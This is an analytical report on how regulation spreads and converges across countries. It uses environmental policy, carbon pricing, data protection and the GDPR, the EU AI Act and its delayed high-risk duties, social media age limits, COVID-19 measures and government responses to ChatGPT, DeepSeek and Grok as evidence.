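Countries were much more likely to agree that a problem needed a rule than to agree on how strict the rule should be. The low figure for settings is only partly due to countries that had no rule. For the 21 policies with a numerical setting, the adoption rates imply that both countries had the policy in about 73% of pairs by 2000. Those pairs must then have scored only about 45% on average, on a scale where 100% means identical limits.

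The last two rows show the effect of EU law. On items with a binding standard, pairs of EU members were clearly more alike than the average pair. On items without one, they were about as alike as the average pair (46% against 45%), so EU membership alone made almost no difference. The items in each row changed over the period, as the number with a binding standard grew from 9 to 45.

The published adoption rates also imply that in 1990 a country had about a 64% chance of having a given policy if another country picked at random from the sample had it, and a 31% chance if the other country lacked it. By 2000 the chances were 83% and 61%. With all pairs pooled, phi, which measures how well one country's rules predicted another's, rose from about 0.19 in 1970 to 0.33 in 1990, then fell to 0.22 in 2000. Similarity in presence still more than doubled during the 1990s. Most of that increase came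 from countries adopting more policies overall, as the average policy spread from 46% of the countries to 78%.

The choice of policies probably makes the trend look steeper too. At least five of the 24 countries had adopted each policy on the list by 2000, so the list excludes proposals that every government had turned down. Anyone who lists AI restrictions today lacks this hindsight and will include some that never spread.

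### Why some pairs converged more than others

Holzinger and colleagues tested three international explanations: binding harmonisation, regulatory competition and communication, which is their name for learning and emulation among officials who meet regularly in international organisations. In simplified form, the model was

gain in similarity over a decade = c + β₁(both in the EU) + β₂(shared binding commitments) + β₃(shared memberships) + β₄(trade with each other) + controls

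The measure of binding commitments gives more weight to institutions that can enforce their rules. The measure of shared memberships is a proxy for communication, and gives more weight to long-standing memberships and to organisations whose members interact often. The controls include culture, income, green parties, pollution and how similar the two countries already were.

The next table converts the coefficients into extra percentage points of convergence per decade. The last three rows compare pairs that differ by one standard deviation.

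| | All items | Presence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries in the EU | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| More shared binding commitments | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| More shared memberships | 3.6 | 6.4 | −2.1 |
| More trade with each other | 1.1 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

None of the trade effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, and trade explained convergence no better when the researchers looked only at trade-related policies. The figures for EU membership (3.0) and shared memberships (−2.1) are significant only at the 10% level.

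Binding commitments made countries more alike both in which rules they had and in how strict those rules were. Communication made them more alike in which rules they had but, if anything, slightly less alike in strictness. If AI policy works the same way, summits and expert networks will lead governments to legislate on the same subjects but will do little to align their thresholds. Some environmental limits did converge without binding commitments. No international law limited the heavy metals that factories could discharge into rivers, yet national limits became stricter and more alike, with Hungary, for instance, copying Germany's.

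The finding about communication is less secure than the one about binding law. The researchers observed only which organisations countries belonged to, not whether they communicated there, and countries that have shared many memberships for decades are alike in ways that no set of controls fully captures. The same doubt applied to the networks of bank supervisors. Each country also appears in 23 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the standard errors probably understate the true uncertainty.

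The effects are also modest. Average similarity rose by 27 percentage points in the 1990s alone, while each of these factors accounts for a difference of 3 or 4 points between pairs of countries. The model includes a separate term for each decade, which absorbs anything that affected all the countries at once, such as the worldwide growth of environmentalism. The results therefore don't show how much of the general rise came from a common shock.

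### Did countries undercut each other?

According to the usual theory of regulatory competition, the risk that governments will weaken their rules depends on what the rules cover. A strict limit on a factory's emissions raises its costs, so its owners ask for relief or threaten to move, and governments are expected to keep weakening their limits. A strict product standard, such as a limit on car exhaust, also applies to imports, so foreign manufacturers have to meet it and may want the same standard at home.

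Holzinger and colleagues (2009) counted every change to 17 numerical limits and targets between 1970 and 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rule stricter and 53 made it looser. A country's first limit counts as stricter, however lax it is. Even for factories and power plants, where the theory predicts a race to the bottom, 229 of 253 changes were towards stricter rules. The average limit on carbon monoxide from cars fell from 38.65 grams per kilometre in 1970 to 2.80 in 2000.

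Some of the 53 downward changes did not relax anything. Sixteen were purely technical changes concerning nitrogen oxides from cars. Others occurred in Mexico and Eastern Europe, where governments introduced realistic limits for the first time in the 1990s. Most Eastern European countries had previously kept some extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation, without implementing them. A researcher who compared only the written limits would record a loosening, even though enforcing a moderate limit restricts pollution more than ignoring a strict one.

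Knill and colleagues' main caveat is this gap between law and practice. A country with weak environmental protection can improve its reputation by adopting strict standards, then protect its industry by not applying them. There may therefore be a race to the bottom in implementation, which the project did not measure. The money-laundering rules suggest that this could happen in practice, since nearly every country adopted them but compliance is patchy.

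Competition may also have had an indirect effect. Governments that foresaw a race to the bottom had a reason to agree on binding minimum standards. If they acted for that reason, the model's estimate of the effect of harmonisation would include convergence that competition had indirectly caused. Knill and colleagues consider this plausible but could not test it with their data. If this happened, fields without such agreements are more exposed to undercutting than the environmental record suggests.

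### How far does this carry beyond Europe?

By 2000, 21 of the 24 countries were EU members, candidates or close associates. Only three of the 276 pairs (those among the United States, Japan and Mexico) lie wholly outside this group, and the sample does not include China, India or any country in Africa. Pairs with at least one country outside the EU still averaged about 52% in 2000, but many of them included a candidate adapting its laws to join, or Norway or Switzerland, which also followed EU legislation.

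The average does not reliably predict what a single country will do, as the United States shows. It had 13 of the 40 policies in 1980, somewhat above the average of about 10. It still had 13 in 1990, and by 2000 it had 17, the fewest of any country, while Denmark and the Netherlands had 39. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger suggest in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence* that part of the gap may reflect the powers of the American states, whose laws the count leaves out. A comparison of national AI laws could easily understate American restrictions in the same way, because it would miss whatever California and New York require. EU membership did not guarantee a high count, because EU law covered only about half of the list. Ireland, for example, had 26 policies.

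Convergence was also slow, with average similarity reaching only 14% after ten years and 29% after twenty. Single policies could spread much faster, especially later in the period. Only three of the countries had a policy on carbon dioxide from heavy industry in 1990, but seventeen did by 2000. Over the same decade, eco-audits (formal reviews of a firm's environmental performance) spread from 8% of the countries to 75%. Knill and colleagues examined six policies that took off in the 1990s and found that EU law covered only three of them. A particular AI restriction could thus become common within a decade even if countries' AI rules as a whole remained very different.

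### Carbon pricing: local costs and global benefits

Many of the 40 policies, such as those for clean bathing water or quieter roads, mainly benefit the country that adopts them, but carbon pricing benefits the whole world through a cooler climate. A government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide, or it can cap total emissions and let firms buy and sell permits, which is called emissions trading. Either way, its own economy bears the cost, so each country has a reason to leave the effort to others. A limit on developing dangerous AI systems would create much the same incentives, whereas a safety standard for AI products is more like a limit on car exhaust, which mainly benefits the country that adopts it.

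Carbon pricing has spread despite this problem. The number of carbon taxes and trading systems in operation grew from 5 in 2005 to 80 in 2025, according to Outlook Business's *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP*. By 2026 there were 87, and every large middle-income economy had one or was planning one, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). But more than three decades after the first carbon taxes, these 87 policies cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

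How much did countries influence each other? Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*, studied 179 countries from 1988 to 2021 with a hazard model, similar in purpose to the one for American states:

h = h₀(t) × exp(domestic conditions) × exp(6.7 × W)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance of adoption in year t, and W is the share of other countries that already have a carbon price, weighted so that large economies and nearby ones count for more. If Canada were the only country with a carbon price, the yearly chance of adoption in the United States would be about 16% higher than if no country had one. On the same basis, France would raise Germany's chance by 17%, Japan would raise China's by 10%, and China would raise the United States' by only 3%, because the two are far apart.

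These relative increases are small in absolute terms. Assuming a baseline chance of 1% a year, Linsenmeier and colleagues roughly estimate that Canada's example would raise the probability that the United States adopts a carbon price within ten years from 9.6% to 11.0%. With their alternative baseline of 5% a year, the probability would rise from 40% to 45%.

Small effects of one country's policy on another's can add up. In simulations that start from the policies in force in 2020, diffusion increases the share of countries with a carbon price in 2050 by 11 percentage points, or by 29 points if the baseline chance of adoption is twice as high. Linsenmeier and colleagues calculate that in 76% of the countries without a carbon price in 2020, adopting one would cut emissions more through its effect on other countries than at home. This is mostly because these countries emit so little themselves.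 The calculation assumes that a carbon price cuts emissions by the same percentage everywhere, whatever the price.

The statistical evidence for this influence is decent but not overwhelming. EU countries adopted emissions trading through a joint law, and the dataset records this as many separate adoptions in 2003, which could look like neighbours influencing each other. But the estimate barely changed when the researchers gave each continent its own baseline, which should remove most of that problem. Their placebo test, which replaced real distances with random ones, is less reassuring than they suggest. The effect was not significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that a significant result was unlikely anyway.

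The effect also loses statistical significance when the model treats carbon taxes and emissions trading as separate policies. Dolphin and Pollitt (2021) treated them separately in *The International Diffusion of Climate Policy* and found mixed results. Countries with better access to foreign clean technology tended to adopt carbon taxes earlier, but not emissions trading. Countries with common legacy institutions influenced each other's decisions on feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable electricity. Linsenmeier and colleagues think the two sets of results are compatible, because governments often decide to price carbon before they choose how. In the terms used for the 24 countries, the presence of a policy may spread while each country still chooses its own instrument. Linsenmeier and colleagues describe the earlier research on other climate laws and policies as mixed too.

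Emissions trading systems also differ a great deal. In *The political roots of divergence in carbon market design* (2019), Gulbrandsen, Wettestad and colleagues compared nine systems, including those of the EU, California, China, South Korea and Kazakhstan. They had expected convergence but found "substantial divergence". According to a summary on the website of the journal Climate Policy, *Bye, bye global carbon market?* (2019), the designers knew the other systems well, especially the EU's, and deliberately changed the caps, the sectors covered, the price controls and the enforcement rules to suit local politics. Since the 1990s, many experts had expected the national markets to merge into one, but only a few have linked, such as Switzerland's with the EU's and Quebec's with California's.

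Governments can influence each other without their rules becoming more alike. Kazakhstan modelled its carbon market on the EU's, while California studied the EU's and deliberately departed from it on some points. Both are cases of diffusion, and Gulbrandsen and Wettestad (2016) conclude in *Evolving Carbon Market Systems* that diffusion can explain why designs diverge as well as why they converge. A country that studies the EU's AI law before writing its own could likewise end up with a less similar law than if it had ignored the EU's.

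Prices vary even more than designs. World Bank figures reported in Green.earth's *Carbon pricing revenues hit 107 billion in 2025* show that the average carbon price has doubled in ten years to nearly $21 a tonne, with Norway's tax just under $170 and prices in Indonesia, Ukraine and Poland below $1. The Polish figure is somewhat misleading because Poland also belongs to the EU's trading system, where prices are far higher. Late adopters have not been systematically more lenient, as Linsenmeier and colleagues found no clear trend over time in countries' starting prices.

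Their model also treats adoption as permanent, but governments can reverse it. Canada, whose example was supposed to make adoption more likely in the neighbouring United States, abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025. Largely as a result, worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% that year, to $27 billion, as H2 Bulletin reported in *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

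## Have technology rules been copied across borders?

Data protection law, which governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people, is the closest precedent for AI law. Both regulate many of the same companies, and the best-known version of each comes from the EU. Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and by March 2025, 172 countries had one (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first such law over the whole period, and 5.4 a year have done so since 2020.

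The number of countries with a general data privacy law depends on what counts as a country and as a general law. *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know* reports that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 144 countries as of January 2025. Simpson's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* counts 179 of 240 jurisdictions, and those 179 are home to about 80% of the world's population. Simpson's count is presumably higher because the directory lists territories separately.

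The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The number of countries passing their first data protection law each year hardly changed afterwards. Greenleaf's count of countries with such laws more than doubled to 162 in the dozen years to 2023 (Swift, 2023, *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*), so it was below 81 in 2011. It reached 120 in early 2017. The count therefore rose by at least 6.5 countries a year before 2017 and by about 6.5 a year from then until 2025.

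The number of countries still without a law was shrinking, however. Assuming 240 jurisdictions could have adopted one, about 5% of those still without a law did so each year before 2017, and about 7% did afterwards. The GDPR may have caused this rise, but the rate also rises as more countries adopt when adoption follows an ordinary S-shaped curve. The IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* gives a much smaller increase in the number of countries with laws, from 120 in 2017 to 137 in 2024, but it appears to compare Greenleaf's broad count with the IAPP's own narrower one.

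The GDPR probably influenced the content of data privacy laws more than their number. Only 12 countries passed a first law in 2023 and 2024, and *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concluded that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new ones. A country that rewrites a weak law from the 1990s on the European model does not add to the number of countries with a law.

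The count also doesn't measure how strongly the laws are enforced. Of 14 jurisdictions that Cullen International (2026) compared, 10 leave enforcement to a single data protection authority, and recent cases have involved companies as large as Google, Meta and TikTok. Those cases show that some authorities will act against the biggest firms, but they are little evidence of ordinary compliance across 172 countries. To measure compliance, researchers would have to approach firms directly, as they did in the experiments on anonymous companies.

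### Adequacy decisions and the American exception

The EU rewards countries whose data protection resembles its own. A company may send personal data out of the EU without further safeguards only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has decided that the destination protects data adequately, which the EU's highest court interprets as essentially equivalent to EU protection. Otherwise, the company usually has to rely on standard contract clauses and check whether the destination's laws undermine them. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, other countries are interested in meeting the GDPR's standards because they want to keep data flowing to and from the EU.

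An adequacy decision does not require a law identical to the EU's. Japan obtained one in 2019 after issuing supplementary rules that give data from the EU more protection than Japanese law otherwise provides. Only a small minority of the countries with data protection laws have such a decision, although some of the others may have hoped for one when they legislated.

The United States has privacy laws for particular sectors, such as health care, but no general federal law. Of the 14 jurisdictions Cullen International (2025) compared, only the US lacked a comprehensive national framework. The EU and the US have instead used special arrangements to keep data flowing. The EU's highest court struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, and the current one, from 2023, covers only American companies that commit to its principles. Ireland's regulator has also fined Meta €1.2 billion, the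 largest privacy fine so far, for sending Europeans' data to the US, but neither the rulings nor the fine has led the US to pass a general privacy law.

But 24 American states have enacted comprehensive consumer privacy laws, and 20 of those laws were in effect by July 2026. Crum lists California's 2018 law and Brazil's national law among those the GDPR inspired. As in environmental policy, counting only national laws understates the regulation American companies face at home.

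### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through the market. It is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules in other countries too, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into law. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists Bradford's five conditions:

1. The EU market is so large that companies want to stay in it.
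2. The EU has the regulatory capacity to design its rules and impose them.
3. The rules are strict enough that a company that meets them will probably satisfy other countries as well.
4. The target is inelastic, which means that regulation does not drive it away. A bank can move its trading desk to avoid a rule, but a company that wants European customers has to sell where they live.
5. The product is non-divisible, so that making one version for the EU and another for everyone else is impossible or too expensive.

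Data protection met these conditions fairly well. Crum notes that Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards worldwide, and that a major reason was the difficulty of dividing data flows by country.

Non-divisibility is mostly a question of cost. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a company that has already decided to make a compliant product for the EU. In simplified form, it will sell that product everywhere if

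cost of maintaining a second version > cost of selling the EU version elsewhere

The left side includes separate development and testing, which can be expensive if the two versions have to diverge early. The right side includes the sales a company loses because the EU version is more expensive or does less. If a second version would cost €20 million a year and selling the EU version elsewhere would cost €5 million, the company will sell only the EU version. If the versions differ only in their paperwork, the left side falls almost to zero, and the company has little reason to follow EU rules anywhere else.

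De jure diffusion can follow, because a company that already meets EU rules at home has less to lose from a similar domestic law and may lobby for one. Siegmann and Anderljung describe three other routes. Foreign governments may see the EU law as a good blueprint, the EU may promote it in international bodies, or the EU may make trade benefits conditional on similar rules, as with adequacy decisions.

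### What researchers expected of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which learn from broad data, can do many different tasks and can be built into many products.

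In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect, but only for parts of the Act. The table gives their expectations for products sold outside the EU.

| Part of the proposal | Expected de facto effect |
|---|---|
| High-risk: medical devices, some worker management, legal and biometric systems | Particularly likely |
| High-risk: credit scoring and various government uses | Less likely, because these markets are more regional |
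| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Modest chance |
| Bans on certain uses | Small chance |
| Models that developers can build into many products | Possible, though the proposal did not yet cover them directly |

High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so even complete success in the first row would have left most AI products unaffected. Siegmann and Anderljung expected foreign laws to follow mainly in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely than the US to borrow from the Act, because it had borrowed from EU laws before, but they thought it was unlikely to protect individuals from the state's use of AI.

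Others were more doubtful from the start. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* accepted that the Act would affect companies abroad but expected only a limited Brussels effect. Crum later proposed a model called experimentalist governance, in which no jurisdiction sets the standard. Governments facing the same uncertain problem, including the EU, watch each other's efforts and copy selectively. Policies that work may converge over time, but they can stay different where conditions differ. Carbon markets developed in much this way.

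### Can companies comply in Europe alone?

Since 2025 the main dispute has been about non-divisibility. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that companies can divide AI compliance by market much more easily than data protection compliance. Once companies had rebuilt their data collection and storage systems to comply with the GDPR, a weaker parallel system for other countries would have been an extra expense. An AI provider can offer the same model everywhere but vary the documents, giving European customers the full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum.

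Christoph made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, because EU rules may eventually require changes to the models themselves. M. V. Iradukunda had already gone further in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme. Iradukunda argued that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model throughout, not to the product around it, and that companies that sign the code will treat it as their global baseline because adapting a model to each market is costly.

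Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Before releasing such a model in the EU or significantly updating it, a company has to identify the risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The company also has to send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, and report serious incidents.

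Each argument is right about some of these measures. A company that protects its model against theft protects it for customers everywhere, since thieves would get the same model wherever they took it from. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also changes the model itself. But companies can filter requests and answers in one country but not another, and they can easily send a report to only one regulator. They can also delay releasing a model in the EU, as Google did with its Bard chatbot in 2023, or not release it there at all.

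California's 2025 law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also requires them to report serious incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its central categories of harm have no direct counterpart in EU law. A developer could therefore run the same safety tests for both jurisdictions and still have to write different reports. If it applies those tests worldwide, an outside observer will struggle to tell how much each law influenced that decision.

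AI documentation could become less likely to differ between countries if the EU made its documents useful elsewhere. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (February 2026), Christoph proposed a standard summary for every evaluation, stating which version of a model was tested, what access the testers had and what methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without ordering new tests. If companies all write their reports differently, every country will design its own template. Christoph expected this approach to work best in countries that import AI, because countries with their own AI industries may want to develop domestic testing even if it costs more.

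For the Brussels effect to matter, the rules must also require more than companies would do anyway. CSET judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, so it could have a real effect if companies adopt it widely. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still comply with the Act, but they can choose other ways to do so. The EU began enforcing its duties for general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there is very little experience to test either argument against.

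### What other countries took from the Act

South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Vietnam borrowed very different amounts from the EU. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, and requires companies to label AI-generated content. It has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. According to an analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the Korean law works through secondary rules and non-binding guidelines, so many obligations remain vague until officials fill them in.

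Japan took much less. Its 2025 law promotes AI development and use and asks companies to cooperate with government policy, but imposes no fines. Almada points out that commentators sometimes describe both the Korean and Japanese laws as influenced by the EU, even though both countries focused on innovation and avoided the stricter requirements.

Brazil's bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, is the closest to the Act. It bans some uses, classes others as high-risk and sets substantial fines, but it puts more emphasis than the Act does on the rights of people affected by AI decisions. Schwab and colleagues still described Brazil as legislating in mid-2026. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk but leaves much of the detail to government decrees.

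In the terms used for environmental policy, these countries mostly match the EU on presence and partly on instrument, but much less on setting. They differ even more in legal force. Schwab and colleagues examined jurisdictions including South Korea, Japan and Brazil, and found none outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A company that had prepared for the EU's rules would recognise South Korea's risk categories, but the penalty for ignoring them would be far smaller.

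Few other countries have followed the EU closely on AI. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Peru has passed two AI laws that echo the EU's, but analysts warned that it lacks the oversight to make them work. The GDPR drew a stronger response, but the comparison is a little unfair because data protection laws had been spreading for more than forty years before it.

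Adoption dates can also mislead about who copied whom. American lawyers described Colorado's AI law as influenced by the EU's approach, but Almada notes that Colorado adopted it before the EU had formally adopted its own Act. Colorado's legislators could read the EU's drafts, yet a hazard model that used only adoption dates would count Colorado as the leader. Shared wording is not conclusive either. The EU based its definition of an AI system on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so two laws with the same definition may both have taken it from the OECD.

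Countries copied the AI Act less than the EU had hoped. Almada suggests that many lack the technical and legal expertise to apply such a law, and that some legislators avoid following the EU because they want a local solution. The Act is also hard to copy in a useful form. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) calls it a "legal exoskeleton", in which hard law surrounds a softer core of technical standards, and says it is not well designed for export. A country that copies the text still needs standards that specify, for example, how accurate a high-risk system has to be.

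### The delay of the high-risk duties

The EU itself ran into this problem in 2026, when the standards were late and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies and check products. EU lawmakers gave both delays as reasons for amending the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The next table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with the original dates added.

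| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First bans, and a duty to train staff in using AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules above begins |
| December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
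| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | High-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

The EU retreated only in part. The amendment added bans and, as the law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), left the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models in place. But it softened the duty to train staff, so companies now only have to take measures that support AI literacy.

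But the delay affects the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread. Medical devices were among their strongest candidates, and the high-risk duties will not apply to them until four years after the Act entered into force. Until then, manufacturers have less reason to build a compliant version for Europe or sell it elsewhere, so nobody has yet been able to properly test Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about high-risk products.

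Foreign governments will also have to wait longer for evidence. Before 2028, a legislator in Brazil will have no results from companies bound by the EU's high-risk duties to show whether those duties prevent harm or how much they cost. South Korea, which borrowed from the EU, has applied its rules on high-impact AI since January 2026, almost two years ahead of the EU's equivalent, so it may provide the first lessons about this kind of law. Those lessons will be of limited use to the EU if Korean companies mostly ignore duties that carry such small fines.

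The delay also weakens regulatory capacity, one of Bradford's five conditions. Governments that were considering a similar law have now seen that even the EU could not get its own ready on time. The law firm King & Spalding called the need for an extension a "structural deficiency" in the framework, but that seems too harsh for a timetable problem that finished standards would solve.

Competition may also have played a part. Crum reported that pressure from the US government and from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause by the summer of 2025. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, linked the expected delay to lobbying and to American and Chinese plans for rapid AI development. The amending regulation mentions innovation and the burden on companies, but not rival powers. If rivalry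 did contribute, American and Chinese choices helped loosen EU rules, the reverse of the influence the Brussels effect predicts.

### Age limits for social media

A much simpler rule has attracted imitators faster. In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Parents cannot exempt their children. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies and none for children or parents.

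Other governments announced their own limits before they could see any results. In November 2025, Denmark's government proposed an age limit of 15, with an exception from 13 if parents agreed, and Malaysia's government announced a limit of 16. France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister announced a limit of 16 in February. In September 2026, the European Commission set out plans for an EU Kids Act that include a "social media delay" and protection that varies with a child's age, according to Cullen International.

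Some of these governments would probably have acted without Australia's example, even though the sequence looks like diffusion from Australia. Parents and politicians in many countries were worried about the same platforms at the same time, and Australia was not the first to act. France passed a law in 2023 that required parental consent below the age of 15, although it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. Florida banned accounts for children under 14 in early 2024. Australia's ban had not yet had any effects when the early followers acted, so they could learn from it only that a democratic government could pass such a ban over the objections of large technology companies.

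The speed is also easy to exaggerate by counting announcements and single-chamber votes as laws in force. EU members also need their limits to fit EU law, as France discovered. Even among governments that want a limit, the minimum age ranges from 14 to 16, and some allow parental consent while Australia does not. Similarly, in 2016 the GDPR let each member state choose the age, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to online services using their data. Member states chose ages across the whole range.

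## Do governments act together after a shared shock?

In the fields covered so far, countries aligned slowly through ordinary lawmaking. Even eco-audits, which spread unusually fast for an environmental policy, took a decade to become common. In an emergency, countries can align within weeks. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured example, because researchers recorded each government's actions day by day.

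### School closures and lockdowns in March 2020

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 OECD countries adopted five nationwide measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running information campaigns. The data include 138 adoptions between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their hospitals, age structures and infection levels differed widely.

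National school closures in 2020 were clustered more closely in time than countries' first reported COVID-19 cases. *The global viralization of policies* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and Oulhote, 2021) covers 186 countries, of which 165 had closed their schools nationally by 1 June 2020. The standard deviation was 18 days for the dates of first reported cases but only 7 days for the closure dates. The two figures would have been equal if every government had closed schools a fixed number of days after its country's first case. Fourteen countries closed their schools before reporting any cases.

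To find out what predicted adoption, Sebhatu and colleagues used a hazard model, here in simplified form:

h = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × earlier adopters in the region + β₂ × democracy + β₃ × death rate + controls)

The analysis counts days from a country's first confirmed case. Each additional country in the region that had already adopted a measure raised the chance of adoption on a given day by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%), so three more would more than double it. The country's own death rate was a poor predictor. If anything, countries with higher death rates adopted measures more slowly. Using confirmed infections instead of deaths did not change the main results.

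More democratic countries acted somewhat later but followed their neighbours more closely. The published coefficients imply that one more adopter in the region raised a country's daily chance of adopting by roughly half if it was one standard deviation above the average on democracy, and by roughly a fifth if it was one standard deviation below.

Sebhatu and colleagues interpret these findings as mimicry, but the evidence for copying is weaker than it appears from the 32% figure. The number of earlier adopters can only rise over time. Because the model counts time from each country's first case, it does not fully separate the effect of that rise from the effect of news that reached every government on the same date, such as the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. The main results held when the researchers added a term for that announcement, but a single before-and-after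 term cannot capture two weeks of rapidly worsening news. Adoption within a country's own region predicted its behaviour more strongly than adoption across the whole OECD, which is better evidence for copying, although the virus also spread regionally.

Governments' responses were also less alike than their timing suggests. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, a comparison of 50 countries, found that 47 closed primary schools but only half imposed a nationwide lockdown. Sebhatu and colleagues' data end in March 2020, before governments began to relax their measures, so they cannot show how quickly countries' policies diverged again. The Nordic countries, which are neighbours with similar institutions, give some idea. According to *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries*, their limits on gatherings varied greatly over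 the pandemic, and their school closures varied to a lesser extent. Iceland kept the mildest level of restrictions on public transport for less than 90 days, while Sweden kept it for more than 450.

### Three chatbots that drew a joint response

No AI event has come close to the pandemic in scale, but three chatbots have each led several governments to act within weeks. The table lists early official action on each, leaving out governments that only asked questions or advised the public.

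| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 | Grok, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited public access | Italy | Italy, South Korea | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines |
| Other early action | Canada, Spain, joint task force of EU privacy regulators | Australia, Taiwan, Canada, parts of the US government | EU, France, UK, India, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, Canada, California |
| Main legal basis | Data protection law | Data protection law; rules for official devices | Online safety and data protection law |
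| Lasting rules that followed | Chinese rules on generative AI; EU duties for general-purpose models | Bans on official devices | UK criminal offence; EU ban |

Italy's data protection authority was the first to act on ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, which it said violated the GDPR. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. Canada and Spain opened investigations in April. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, even though the GDPR applied in all of them.

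DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot in January 2025 that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block within days, again under the GDPR. In mid-February, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended until the company improved its handling of personal data, and downloads resumed in late April. Australia, Taiwan, Canada and several American agencies and states banned the app from official devices, a narrower measure that binds only government staff. Britain, France and Germany did not restrict public access in those first weeks. The device bans have outlasted South Korea's suspension.

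The response to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was much broader. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photo of a real person and have it produce a sexualised version. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. At least twelve jurisdictions took official action in January 2026, counting France separately from the EU. One was California, whose attorney general opened an investigation. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Deeg, 2026), a monthly summary of digital policy in the G20 countries, covers most of the others, and dig.watch reported that Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok.

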